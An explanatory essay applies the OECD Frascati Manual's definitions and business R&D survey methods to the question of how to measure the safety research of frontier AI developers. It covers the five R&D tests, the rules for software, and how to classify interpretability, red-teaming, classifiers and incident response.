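# The Frascati Manual and official business research surveys as a template for measuring AI safety research

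## What the Frascati Manual is and why it might be used for AI safety research

The Frascati Manual is a set of international guidelines for defining research and development (R&D) and collecting statistics on it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly high-income countries, publishes the manual. National statistical offices follow it when they ask companies, universities and public laboratories how much research they do. Because the offices share definitions, an economist can compare Korea's research spending with Norway's and expect the two figures to measure roughly the same thing. The current edition, the seventh, is the *Frascati Manual 2015* (OECD, 2015).

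The OECD defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge or devise new applications of it. This includes basic research, which has no particular use in view; applied research, which aims at a practical objective; and experimental development, which draws on existing knowledge and produces new knowledge to make or improve products or processes. A firm may count an activity as R&D only if it passes five tests, including novelty.

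A handful of companies train the most capable AI models and also do research meant to keep those models from causing serious harm. People disagree about whether the companies do enough of this research, and no statistical office appears to publish a figure for how much they do. The Frascati system is a natural place to look for a method, because statistical offices have used it for sixty years to collect similar figures from firms that would rather not show them to competitors.

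### Origins and upkeep

In June 1963 the OECD met national experts on research statistics at the Villa Falconieri in Frascati, a town near Rome. The meeting produced *Proposed Standard Practice for Surveys of Research and Development*, which became known as the Frascati Manual. Kuusisto and Flowers (2024), in *Frascati Manual and Evolution in the Collection of Data*, trace the demand for it to 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and Western governments wanted to know the size of their own research effort. This is one insider's account, based on a personal communication from Chris Freeman, the economist who drafted the first edition. Plenty of data existed at the time, but governments had not agreed on how to treat it, so they could not compare their figures with each other's.

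The first edition, about 60 pages long, counted work as R&D if it broke new ground and excluded work that followed an established pattern. Making a prototype counted, but setting up a line for trial production did not. To reach a total, a statistician was to take all the activity of specialised research organisations, subtract the non-research work, and add research done elsewhere, such as in production units. Someone measuring safety research at an AI company today would probably start the same way, taking all the work of the safety teams, subtracting their non-research work, and adding the safety research of other teams.

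The Frascati Manual described itself as "only the first stage of a prolonged effort". It largely ignored individual inventors because data on them were too hard to collect.

Since then, the OECD's Working Party of National Experts on Science and Technology Indicators (NESTI) has maintained the manual. Its delegates come from statistical offices, ministries and research councils, so many of the people who write the rules work for the bodies that have to apply them. John Jankowski of the US National Science Foundation was one of the two lead editors of the 2015 edition, and staff of the UK's Office for National Statistics and Statistics Canada took leading roles in the revision groups. NESTI also maintains related manuals, including the Oslo Manual on innovation.

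Kuusisto and Flowers stress that member countries negotiate the text. The OECD circulated the second edition to them about two years before adopting it, and every revision has involved a trade-off between wider coverage and figures that stay comparable over time. Coverage has still widened. The 1976 edition added the social sciences and humanities, the 1994 edition gave far more detail on software and environmental research, and the 2002 edition dealt with services. By 2015 the manual had grown to 402 pages. Its use has spread well beyond the OECD's members, and since a 2008 revision of the international rules for national accounts, statisticians have relied on its definitions to count R&D as investment.

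New subjects can therefore be added to the manual, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure AI safety research, but revisions are slow. Thirteen years passed between the sixth and seventh editions, and an AI company can go through many generations of models in that time. But a national office can add a question to its own survey much sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for the OECD to revise the manual.

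### From a firm's accounts to a national total

The OECD does not question firms itself. It sets the standard, and national offices run the surveys.

Suppose a British software company spends £12 million in a year on research by its own staff and pays a university £3 million for more. The statistical office sends the company a questionnaire. The finance department reviews the year's spending on wages, materials and equipment, asks the engineers which projects meet the definition of R&D, and enters £12 million as intramural spending, which means research performed inside the company, whoever pays for it. The £3 million goes on a separate line as extramural spending, because the university will report that work as its own and the national total should count it only once. The office checks the company's answers, estimates any that other companies left out, and scales up the results from the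 companies it surveyed to all the companies it wants to cover. The total is business enterprise expenditure on R&D, or BERD, which is also the name of the surveys in the United States and the United Kingdom. The office withholds any figure that would reveal too much about one company, then publishes the totals and reports them to the OECD.

Statisticians add the research of government, universities and private non-profit bodies to BERD to get a country's gross expenditure on R&D, which they usually express as a percentage of national output. If a minister promises to raise that percentage, outsiders can check whether it rose. The OECD states in the foreword that advice on what such policy targets should be is beyond the manual's scope.

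This arrangement has a fairly clear attraction for a secretive industry, because each company classifies its own projects, only the statistical office sees its answers, and the public sees only the total across companies.

### Targets that nobody can check

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of how such a company might divide its computing power, or compute, among three uses that compete for the same chips. The company can serve customers by running its models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. It can do capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same work more cheaply. Or it can do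 AI safety research, which aims to make those systems less likely to cause serious harm. Gan also warns that an outsider would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, since legitimate safety work can advance capability too.

People have set targets for the safety share anyway, and Gan collects three. In 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to "superintelligence alignment", roughly the problem of getting AI systems far more capable than humans to do what humans intend. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argued that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. It also proposed limits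 on the model a developer uses for research and a monthly ceiling on risk.

The 20 percent, the 33 percent and the minimum are not directly comparable because they are shares of different things. Bengio and his co-authors meant a share of budgets, while the other two are shares of compute. "Safety and ethical use" is also much broader than superintelligence alignment, and safety research that is not transparent would earn no credit under the AI Futures Project's rule.

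Even when people agree on what counts as safety research, its measured share depends heavily on the denominator. In Gan's reference case, a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety research then gets 5 percent of all compute, or about 9 percent of research compute (5 out of 55). Neither figure is safety's share of the research budget, because the budget also covers salaries, and safety research may need more or fewer people per chip than capability research does.

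OpenAI's pledge also applied only to the compute the company had secured by a certain date, and frontier developers' compute grows fast. If OpenAI's total doubled three times, the pledged 20 percent would come to 2.5 percent of the new total, and the company could still say it had kept its word. In May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, OpenAI dissolved the team it had set up for this work. It does not appear to have published how much compute the team received, so outsiders cannot tell from the company's own figures whether the amount fell short of 20 percent, or by how much.

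Gan's results give some idea of why the missing measure matters. The 5 percent for safety research is not a measured figure but part of a scenario that Gan calibrated to a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan uses the model to work out whether customers or capability research should give up compute when a regulator wants more safety research. In the baseline, it is better to take the compute from customers if they could use the compute that capability research eventually frees. Once research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, it is better to take it from capability research. Gan then looked at one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent in the reference case. Based on those accounts, capability research should give up the compute.

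One real number was enough to reverse the recommendation. But company accounts are of limited use for measuring safety research, because compute "outside paying customers" combines safety research with capability research and the company's other internal work.

### The missing figure in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It includes the prospectus for investors and gives far more financial detail than a private company normally releases. If an AI company ever disclosed a figure for safety research, its S-1 would be a likely place to find it.

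Anthropic filed a draft confidentially in June 2026, and Reuters saw a copy. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had not disclosed how much it spent on safety research. The company did tell investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* said instead that the company had not disclosed its spending on "AI research". The Indian Express's wording is more plausible, because US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense but not to split it by purpose. Both articles rely on Reuters' account, so they count as one piece of evidence.

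That evidence concerns the draft. Anthropic released the public version, its *S-1*, on 26 October 2026 and has since amended it. The spending figures that reporters took from the public versions cover all compute and infrastructure. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. After the first amendment, on 2 November, CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gave $18.8 billion for the first nine months, out of $34.5 billion in operating expenses. It also reports that Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, so readers cannot determine the safety share from the hardware the company rents.

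Anthropic added material on safety in that amendment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company now warns it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This warning describes a risk but doesn't show how much the company spends to reduce it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), of 17 November, gave investors a price range of $70 to $78 a share.

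The public versions of the filing probably lack a safety figure, but this is unconfirmed. Reporters writing about revenue and losses could have missed one, since the draft had 261 pages of main text. The evidence that the draft lacks a figure is Reuters' reading of it. Anthropic did release two shares in a blog post, as The Indian Express notes, but they cover only a single sample week in July. Safety got 6 percent of the compute for AI R&D that week and 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven R&D.

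Without a spending figure, readers of Anthropic's S-1 have to judge by its tone. The writer of the newsletter thezvi read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may be right, but a spending figure would be better evidence than the wording of a document that lawyers draft with liability in mind.

Even a precise number in the prospectus would reflect only one company's idea of what safety research is. A template for a common measure would have to supply a definition, a unit, a way to collect the figures and a way to publish them. The definition has to lead two rival companies to classify the same project in the same way. The unit could be money, staff time or compute, and the choice can change the result. The figures will have to come from companies that have an interest in looking responsible. Publishing them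 is difficult because the industry is so small that, if a total covered two companies, each could subtract its own figure and work out the other's.

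## The five tests that decide what counts as research and development

The OECD defines R&D broadly, as creative and systematic work to add to the stock of knowledge or find new uses for it. That stock includes knowledge of people and society, so a study of how nurses respond to a hospital alarm can be R&D as much as a study of the alarm's circuitry.

Work is R&D because the people doing it are trying to produce new knowledge, whether for profit, for social benefit or for its own sake. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish research on making a product safer from research on making it cheaper.

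The definition is too loose to settle many cases, so the OECD adds five criteria. To count as research and development, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. It must meet all five, whether the company does research continuously or occasionally.

The OECD first set out the criteria as a list in 2015. The *Frascati Manual 2002* had one basic criterion, which required both an appreciable element of novelty and the resolution of scientific or technological uncertainty. It also had a table of supplementary questions about matters such as a project's staff, methods and funding. The OECD maintains that the five criteria were effectively present already and that the list covers the same activities as before. It had good reason to keep the coverage the same, because many countries' laws refer to the manual and users wanted to keep the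 historical data series intact. During the revision, several countries tested the list in interviews with potential R&D performers.

### Applying the tests

A project is novel if it aims at findings that are new to the business and not already used in the industry. Suppose a manufacturer wants a pump for an acid that eats through every known seal. Searching for a material that survives the acid would pass this test, but taking apart a competitor's pump to see how its seal works would not, because the OECD excludes copying, imitation and reverse engineering. The manufacturer could support its claim with a patent search, a review of the technical literature and a record of what existing seals could do when the project began.

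The comparison is harder in a secretive industry, where a competitor may have found a suitable material years ago and told nobody. The manufacturer can only compare its project with the knowledge it can see, so presumably both companies would count their work as R&D, and the national total would include the cost of making the same discovery twice. That seems right for a measure of effort. Repeating an experiment can also be novel if it turns up possible discrepancies with the earlier result.

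The creativity test requires a project to pursue new concepts or ideas that improve on existing knowledge, which rules out routine changes to a product. The OECD treats keeping a weather station's daily temperature log as a standard procedure, even though the numbers are new. Investigating a new way to measure temperature is R&D. A company could show creativity with a project proposal that states the hypothesis and explains what is original about it. The OECD also requires a researcher to contribute to the project, because it assumed in 2015 that human input is inherent to creativity.

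A project is uncertain if the people starting it can't say exactly what it will produce, what it will cost or how long it will take. Building a model to test a technical concept with a high risk of failure is R&D, but building a pre-production unit to obtain a legal certificate is not. Good evidence of uncertainty would be a list of technical risks from the start of the project and a record of the approaches engineers tried and dropped.

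This uncertainty has to be scientific or technical. Taken alone, the 2015 wording about outcome, cost and time could cover almost any business venture, including opening a restaurant. The basic criterion of 2002 is clearer because it refers to scientific or technological uncertainty, a phrase the OECD still uses in its 2015 rules for software. This requirement also excludes market research. A drinks company faces the right kind of uncertainty if it doesn't know whether an additive will stay stable in the bottle, but not if it only doesn't know whether anyone will buy the drink. Developing a new method for measuring consumers' preferences can still count, since the definition covers the social sciences.

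One of the OECD's examples is hard to reconcile with this. Its computing example of experimental development is a start-up that takes code written by researchers and develops the business case for a marketing product. Working out a business case doesn't sound like resolving a technical uncertainty. The example is probably just badly worded, but a company that wanted to report a high R&D figure could cite it.

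To be systematic, a project needs a plan and a budget, and its staff must keep records of what they did and what they found. The records should also show the project's purpose and who paid for it. This is the easiest test to document, because the OECD is asking for things like a project plan, a cost code and a laboratory notebook. The project can be as small as one employee assigned to solve a specific practical problem, provided that the employee is a researcher. A mechanic who happens on a better valve setting during a repair has not done R&D.

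Finally, other researchers must be able to use the results or reproduce them. A glassmaker who runs a planned series of trials and records the furnace temperatures would pass this test, but one who improves by feel and can't explain how would fail, because the OECD does not accept results that exist only in a researcher's mind. Publications and patents are good evidence, but an internal report is enough.

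Secret work can count as research and development, because the OECD expects businesses to protect their results and asks only that they record the process and findings for their own researchers. Including secret work is an advantage over counting published papers, which may be a small and flattering sample of a company's research.

Failed projects count as well. If a hypothesis turns out to be false, or a company can't develop the product it had in mind, the record of the failure still adds to the stock of knowledge. The 2002 edition has a similar rule for software, where an unfinished project can show that an approach will not succeed. An R&D total therefore measures effort. The OECD acknowledges that results are much harder to measure, because they can take years to appear and may benefit someone other than the organisation that did the research.

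### Basic research, applied research and experimental development

The OECD divides R&D into three types by how people expect to use the results. Chemists who study how a class of polymerisation reactions behaves under various conditions are doing basic research. Trying to optimise one of those reactions to make a polymer with particular mechanical properties is applied research. Scaling up the laboratory process, and evaluating ways to manufacture the polymer and make products from it, is experimental development.

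Basic research can still have a direction. A company may study the physics behind energy-saving technologies with no specific use in mind, hoping the knowledge will help with a later problem. The OECD calls this "oriented basic research" and distinguishes it from pure basic research, which seeks knowledge without trying to apply it. For doubtful cases, the OECD suggests asking how soon anyone could apply the results and in how many fields. Work that is further from application and useful in more fields is closer to basic research.

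A project need not go through the three types of R&D in order. Experimental development can raise questions for basic research, and basic research can lead straight to a product. The same staff may do all three, sometimes within one project. In 2002 the OECD warned that respondents' estimates were probably most subjective when they split their R&D among the three types, so a published figure for basic research deserves less trust than the total.

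Product development runs from the first idea to the sale. Experimental development, which people often confuse with it, is one possible stage along the way, and some companies develop products without it. A car maker that tests whether a technology will work in a new model is doing experimental development, because the tests may fail and will produce technical knowledge for the engineers who take over. Installing equipment for mass production and planning the launch are also part of product development, but they are not normally R&D.

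The experimental stage ends when the work no longer meets the five criteria, but that point can be hard to identify. The 2002 edition gives a practical rule that came from the US National Science Foundation. Work is R&D if its main objective is to make further technical improvements. It is no longer R&D if the product is "substantially set" and the main objective is to develop markets, plan production or get a production system running smoothly.

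The OECD illustrates the difficulty with a fighter bomber. After the first pre-production aircraft has reached flight-testing, the manufacturer may need up to ten more airframes to integrate the aircraft into an air defence system. Much of this work is experimental development, because engineers are combining parts that nobody has combined in that setting before, but some of it isn't novel enough to count. Later the manufacturer builds a small batch for operational trials, which is not R&D unless the trials expose a problem that needs new development work. The OECD leaves the cut-off to "engineering judgement". The flight tests can be the largest cost before production, so the choice of cut-off can greatly change the R&D total.

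### Testing, prototypes and compliance

Companies in aviation, medicine and chemicals do a lot of work to make sure their products are safe. Whether a piece of that work counts as R&D depends largely on whether it is routine.

The OECD excludes routine tests even if research staff carry them out. An ordinary blood test at a medical check is not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is, even if the procedure and equipment are the same. The OECD wrote in 2002 that a project may be R&D if undertaken for one reason but not if undertaken for another. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *Question By Question Guidance*, which accompanies the American business survey, companies must likewise leave out routine product testing and quality control unless the work is an integral part of an R&D project.

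Inventing a test can be R&D, but running it routinely is not. If a crash-test laboratory designs a dummy that better measures injuries to children, that work can qualify, but using the dummy to check next year's cars does not. The OECD similarly includes data collection done mainly for a research project, but excludes general records such as a quarterly unemployment survey, even if researchers later use them. A company that monitors its products for faults is therefore not doing R&D simply because its researchers read the logs.

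Work on a prototype counts as R&D as long as the main aim is to improve the prototype. For example, the maker of a pump for corrosive liquids may need several prototypes for life tests with different chemicals, and can use the failures to improve the design. R&D ends when the engineers have made the last modifications and the test results are satisfactory. Building extra copies of the finished prototype doesn't count, even if research staff do it to meet an urgent medical need.

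Some first-of-a-kind projects are both experiments and working equipment, and the OECD counts only the extra cost of the experimental part as R&D. Suppose a new type of icebreaker costs £200 million and a conventional ship that does the same job would cost £170 million. The owner should count about £30 million as R&D. Someone has to estimate what the conventional ship would have cost.

In software, creating a new encryption or security technique is R&D, but using standard methods of encryption or security verification is not. Routine debugging is also excluded, unless programmers do it before experimental development ends. The OECD has since drafted a fuller annex, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025).

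Most compliance work does not count as R&D. The OECD excludes routine compliance with public inspections, standards and regulations, so a factory that samples its waste water for an inspector is not doing R&D. But if a new law limits a pollutant that no existing process can remove, the factory's work to invent a new process should be able to pass all five tests, even though the company would never have started it without the law.

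The OECD is stricter about work that supports policy decisions. It excludes policy advice, legal advice and dealings with the media, but research that gives decision makers a thorough understanding of a social, economic or natural phenomenon can count. The OECD warns of "a significant risk" that organisations will present some kinds of socio-economic consultancy as R&D. A company's internal policy team could make the same mistake.

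### Clinical trials

Clinical trials are probably the best-known safety tests that count as R&D. Before a company can sell a new drug, it must test whether the drug is safe and effective in human volunteers, normally in three phases. A fourth phase takes place after regulators approve the drug.

By convention, statisticians can treat the first three phases of clinical trials as R&D, which helps to keep countries' figures comparable and avoids the need to judge how much uncertainty remains in each trial. Some large phase 3 trials may have fairly predictable results, but they still count. Approval is an imperfect dividing line because a company may wait a long time between the end of phase 3 and permission to manufacture, and any marketing work it starts in the meantime is not R&D.

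Phase 4 trials count only if they "bring about a further scientific or technological advance", so they must still resolve some uncertainty. A study of whether a drug causes a rare side effect that earlier trials were too small to detect would be a good candidate, unlike a study that only confirms what doctors already know about the drug.

The wording of the phase 4 rule is a little awkward. Elsewhere, the manual counts work because of what it is meant to discover, even if the result is negative. The phase 4 rule seems to depend on what the trial achieves, which a company may not know when it fills in the questionnaire. It makes more sense to ask whether the company designed the trial to answer an open scientific question.

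The U.S. Census Bureau avoids the problem by excluding all phase 4 trials, reasoning that the product has already proved technically and commercially feasible. It can do this because the manual is not binding. A company can apply the American rule without examining each trial, but the rule leaves out genuine research into harms that appear only when large numbers of people take a drug. The same study could count as R&D in a country that follows the OECD's rule but be missing from the American total.

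### Judgement at the level of the project

Companies usually have to apply the five tests to whole projects. The OECD defines a project as a set of R&D activities that an organisation manages for a specific purpose, with its own objectives and expected outcomes. Statisticians can generally assume that most projects at a research institute are R&D, but the OECD recommends checking a business's projects against the tests. Work doesn't qualify just because a research department does it, and a small engineering firm may do R&D under the heading of "design and drawing".

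Whether work counts as R&D can depend on how a company divides it into projects. Suppose a railway makes ten changes to its signalling software, each costing £1 million. Every change uses familiar methods, so if the railway treats them as ten projects, it reports no R&D. If it treats them as one project, it may find that nobody knows how to make the changes work together. Under the 2002 edition, the whole £10 million could then count as R&D. The 2015 wording seems closer to counting only the work that resolves the uncertainty.

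Conversely, a company may plan a commercial product using only available technology and then have to do some R&D to make the parts fit together. That R&D should count even though the rest of the project doesn't.

These judgements require someone who understands the technology. In the 2002 edition of the manual, the OECD said that a project involves uncertainty when the solution is "not readily apparent" to someone familiar with the field's common knowledge and techniques. An engineer can usually tell whether a problem meets that standard, while an accountant often can't. But an engineer who has worked on the project for years may think it is more original than it is.

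The accountant may also be using a different definition. *Definitions of Research and Development*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, collects the Frascati definition along with others from federal budgeting, procurement, tax and accounting guidance. The U.S. Census Bureau tells listed companies to start with the R&D expense in their annual accounts. Because companies don't all include the same things in that figure, it then asks them to subtract certain costs, such as phase 4 trials and technical support that is not part of an R&D project. Companies can often find those costs in their accounts, but to learn whether the work was novel, they have to ask the people who did it.

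## Which AI safety work would count as research

Most technical work at an AI company is software development, so the OECD's rules for software largely determine how much of its safety work counts as R&D. Under the 2015 manual, a software project is R&D only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to systematically resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. An upgrade to an existing program can meet this standard, because the OECD accepts that most advances in software are incremental. Using a program for a new purpose isn't enough on its own.

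By 2025 the OECD was getting more requests for clarification about software than about almost anything else in the manual. It responded with *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), which it released in February as a draft annex, open for comment until the end of March. It later published the final version under the same title as a technical paper, changing the label from "Draft Annex" to "Complementary guidance". The new label probably makes little difference, since the OECD had already planned for a technical paper to serve as the annex while the 2015 edition remains in place. The final version still covers machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The detailed rules that follow come from the February draft, and the OECD may have changed some of them after the consultation.

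Software accounted for nearly 43 percent of the R&D that American businesses performed in 2021, so a small change in how companies decide which software work counts as R&D can change the national total substantially. Those decisions are difficult partly because software companies use the words "research" and "development" loosely, and much of what they call development is not experimental development in the OECD's sense.

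### Software inside a research project

Researchers often need software that isn't the point of their research. The OECD suggests that a company count the full cost of such software as R&D if the project as a whole is R&D, the project needs the software, and the software serves only that project. If the software has other uses, the company should count only part of its cost.

The software doesn't have to be new. If an experiment needs a routine program to record readings from a laboratory instrument, the company can include the programmer's time. Similarly, interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations to find out why it produces its outputs, may want a tool that records those computations while the model answers questions. Writing the tool may be routine, but it counts if the interpretability project is R&D and couldn't go ahead without it. If engineers fixing faults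 in the company's chatbot account for half of the tool's use, the company should report about half of the cost as R&D.

The rule about other uses matters much more for the model itself. The OECD tells companies to leave out the cost of software that they expect to earn revenue by itself, and frontier developers train models to sell access to them. The cost of training may still be R&D, but as part of developing a product. Without this rule, a developer could argue that training a new model is a necessary cost of safety research, because weaker models don't show the same dangers. One large training run could then be far larger than everything else in the company's figure for safety research.

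### The stages of a machine-learning project

If the research is intended to produce software, the software project itself must pass the five tests. The OECD goes through a machine learning project stage by stage, following an industrial standard.

At the planning stage, a company can count work on technical questions as R&D, such as whether machine learning could solve the problem and whether the model would be robust, but not work on legal constraints. The OECD adds that a company may need to do R&D to anticipate how an application will affect society. A frontier developer could therefore include a well-designed study of whether people come to depend on its chatbot for emotional support, but not its lawyers' reading of a new AI law.

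Data preparation means collecting, cleaning and labelling the examples a model learns from. It counts as R&D only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Suppose a developer pays people to label a million conversations as harmful or harmless. If researchers use the labels only to test a new detection method, the whole cost counts. If the developer also uses them to decide which customers' accounts to close, it should leave out the part of the cost that serves its ordinary business.

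During model engineering, staff choose a model's design, train it and measure its performance. Practitioners may call this research, but the OECD regards it in most cases as experimental development at best, unless a separate project exists solely to study the features of models. Interpretability fits that exception well. The OECD also expects most practitioners to apply a model from an existing library to their own data. This describes a bank building a fraud detector well, but a frontier developer designs its own models and often doesn't know whether a new training method will work, so more of its model engineering should qualify.

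Evaluation establishes whether a model is ready for use. The OECD sees some similarity between evaluation and phase 3 clinical trials, which statisticians count as R&D by convention, but it does not extend that convention to software. Whether an evaluation counts as R&D depends on whether the project's R&D needs it and what kind of uncertainty it resolves.

When a company deploys the model in a working system, the OECD again looks for remaining uncertainty, as it does with trials of drugs already on sale. The OECD offers guidance from the British tax authority, HMRC, as a useful comparison. That guidance is stricter and presumes that a company has resolved the technical uncertainty by the time it deploys software. The OECD's presumption against R&D is strongest for monitoring and maintenance, but the OECD makes an exception if the company has to rework the model from the beginning. Developing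 a new AI system to do the monitoring is a separate project and may be R&D, even though using the finished system is not.

### Applying the rules to a frontier developer

The OECD's examples include farms, drug companies and online platforms, but not the safety work of frontier AI developers. The table below therefore applies the OECD's rules unofficially, and a national statistical office might classify some of the work differently.

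| Safety work | Would it count as R&D? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Yes | The aim is new knowledge of how models work, and researchers can't predict what they will find. |
| New alignment training methods, meant to make models behave as people intend | Yes, while the method is new | Nobody knows beforehand whether the method will work. Applying an established method to the next model is routine. |
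| Designing a dangerous-capability test, such as one for help with biological weapons | Yes | The OECD counts the development of new or substantially better testing methods. |
| Running an established test before release | Usually not | The method is known, and the developer mainly wants to confirm that it can release the model. |
| Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave | Partly | Searching for unknown kinds of failure counts, but working through a list of known attacks does not. |
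| Building a misuse classifier, which flags dangerous requests or answers | Only if the technique is new | Training a standard classifier on new examples applies a known method. |
| Operating that classifier | No | This is monitoring and maintenance. |
| Incident response | Mostly not | Finding and fixing faults is troubleshooting, unless the fix requires new research. |
| Model security, which protects a model from theft and tampering | Mostly not | Companies largely use standard protections. Inventing a new one counts. |

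The verdict on running established tests is probably the most debatable. One argument for counting them as research is that a new model is more like a new drug than a new patient, because the developer learns something about a product that millions of people may use. Scientific uncertainty is a weaker argument. Nobody knows whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon until the developer tests it, but a doctor doesn't know the result of a blood test in advance either, and the OECD excludes routine blood tests.

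Under HMRC's guidance, testing counts as R&D if the results feed back into development, but not if the technical uncertainties have been resolved and the company only wants to confirm that the product works. So if a developer runs the weapons test halfway through training and changes the training because of the result, the test would be part of an R&D project. If it runs the same test on the finished model to decide whether to release it, the test would be confirmation, and would count only if the model failed and went back for more work.

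A statistical office could avoid these judgements by adopting a convention, as the OECD did for clinical trials, and counting every dangerous-capability test up to release as research. This would make companies' figures easier to compare, but an AI developer could then report more research simply by testing more often. Phase 3 trials are slow and expensive, so a drug company has little reason to repeat one needlessly, whereas an AI developer can rerun an automated test on every minor update.

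Red-teaming is also harder to count when developers hire outside specialists to do it. If the specialists' work is R&D in its own right, they should report it as their own intramural spending, and the developer should report only a purchase of R&D. If they run routine attacks that the developer needs for its own research project, they should report no R&D, and the developer should include their fee in its intramural spending. Both companies have to agree on which case applies, or the statistics will count the work twice or leave it out.

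Official guidance conflicts on whether building misuse classifiers counts as research. The American business survey excludes new software "based on known methods", so a developer that trains a standard classifier on new examples would not report that work. The Australian government's guidance on tax relief describes a fictional company that trains a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. The company can claim for its training runs because experts couldn't have said in advance which combination of variables would work. By that reasoning most misuse classifiers would qualify, since nobody can say in advance which examples will teach a classifier to recognise a disguised request for help with a nerve agent. The American rule matters more here because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and Australia wrote its example for tax claims, not statistics.

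Studying the people who misuse models is easier to classify. The OECD's examples of applied research in computing include an attempt to reduce spam by finding out how spammers operate and what motivates them. A study of how fraudsters use chatbots would be very similar work.

Incident response can also lead to research. If someone gets round a model's safeguards and engineers block the trick with a minor change, the OECD would call the fix troubleshooting. If the trick exposes a weakness that no known method can fix, the work to find a new method is "feedback" R&D and should count. The OECD also allows an aircraft company to count work on a maintenance manual as R&D if it adds lessons from ordinary maintenance as part of an R&D project. A developer could make the same case for a systematic study of its past incidents, but not for the individual incident reports.

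### Safety spending outside research

A survey that followed these rules would leave out much of the spending that protects the public day to day. Suppose a developer spends $40 million one year inventing a misuse classifier. It works, so the next year the company spends $5 million improving it and $90 million running it on every conversation. The company's reported safety research falls from $40 million to $5 million, although its spending on protection has more than doubled.

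If one developer publishes a good safety method, competitors that adopt it are not doing R&D, because the method is no longer new to the industry. If every developer had kept its work secret, they might all have reported R&D on the same problem. A fall in total reported safety R&D could therefore mean that companies had started to share what they know, which most people would welcome.

The research figure can still be correct. A government that finds a vaccine and starts vaccinating people instead of looking for one is doing less vaccine research, but its research budget alone would be a poor measure of its health policy. An AI developer that expected people to judge it by its research figure would have some reason to keep its safety methods experimental, or at least to describe them that way.

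Surveys could instead ask companies to report safety operations on a separate line, including running established tests, operating classifiers, responding to incidents and securing models. In the example, readers would then see research fall by $35 million and operations rise by $90 million, and could infer that the company had put its classifier to use. The Oslo Manual, the OECD's guide to measuring innovation, is a partial precedent. It lists R&D as one of eight kinds of activity that firms may undertake in pursuit of innovation, along with others such as software development and employee training. But firms don't usually operate a finished classifier in pursuit of innovation, so the Oslo list has no ready-made category for it.

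Someone would therefore have to define safety operations, and the five tests would not help. A filter that blocks instructions for making a bomb presumably counts, but one that blocks swearing may protect the company's reputation more than anyone's safety. It is also unclear whether ordinary office cybersecurity counts, although a thief might use a weakness in it to steal a model.

Spending on running a classifier is also hard to interpret, because it rises with the number of customers. A developer whose traffic doubled would report roughly twice the spending without protecting anyone better. If its engineers halved the cost of running the classifier, the company would appear to care less about safety. A statistical office shouldn't add spending on operations and research together, because operations cost more and could easily hide a collapse in research.

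Companies may also say that they can't separate research from operations. Amazon refuses to report R&D separately in its public accounts. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it researches, designs, develops and maintains its products simultaneously, and that any dividing line would be "imprecise". The OECD points out that Amazon's confidential answers to statistical surveys may differ. A frontier developer could make the same argument about a classifier that researchers improve while it is running. Still, the developer could probably estimate how much computing power it used to check customers' conversations and how much it used for experiments, and a rough split would be more useful than a single figure that leaves out operations.

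A separate line for operations is worth having despite these problems, because it would at least show whether a drop in research came with a rise in routine protection.

### When AI systems do the research

The OECD warns that a machine-learning project might no longer count as R&D if automation makes its stages routine. This matters for safety work because frontier developers are using AI systems to do more and more of their own R&D.

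*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety and security research as part of AI R&D, which it divides into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. When the paper was written, AI systems were already contributing at several of these stages. AI wrote half of the new code at Google. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, sometimes more accurately than human experts. AI systems also helped to analyse results by drawing charts and finding patterns across experiments. Evidence on how well they could monitor large training runs was limited. The paper suggests that people may increasingly spend their time checking that experiments are sound.

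Automated work is not necessarily routine in the OECD's sense, because the test of uncertainty doesn't depend on who or what does the work. If an AI system can build a reliable classifier for any new kind of misuse in a day at a known cost, building the next one is no longer R&D. But if a developer sets a thousand AI systems to look for a way to detect whether a model is concealing its aims, nobody knows whether they will find one, so the work is as uncertain as it would be with a thousand people.

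The OECD's requirement for human input is a harder problem. It made sense when machines did only routine work, but it makes much less sense now that an AI system can propose a hypothesis. Read literally, the rule would exclude any project carried out entirely by AI systems, however original the result.

The rule may exclude very little in practice for now. In its draft on software, the OECD describes researchers as people responsible for formulating, planning or overseeing R&D, and requires a company to have at least one. Someone who gives AI systems a research question and checks their conclusions should qualify. But the OECD doesn't say how much oversight is enough, and one person may eventually be responsible for more experiments than anyone could review. A statistical office would then have to decide whether that person was still contributing to each project or only approving it.

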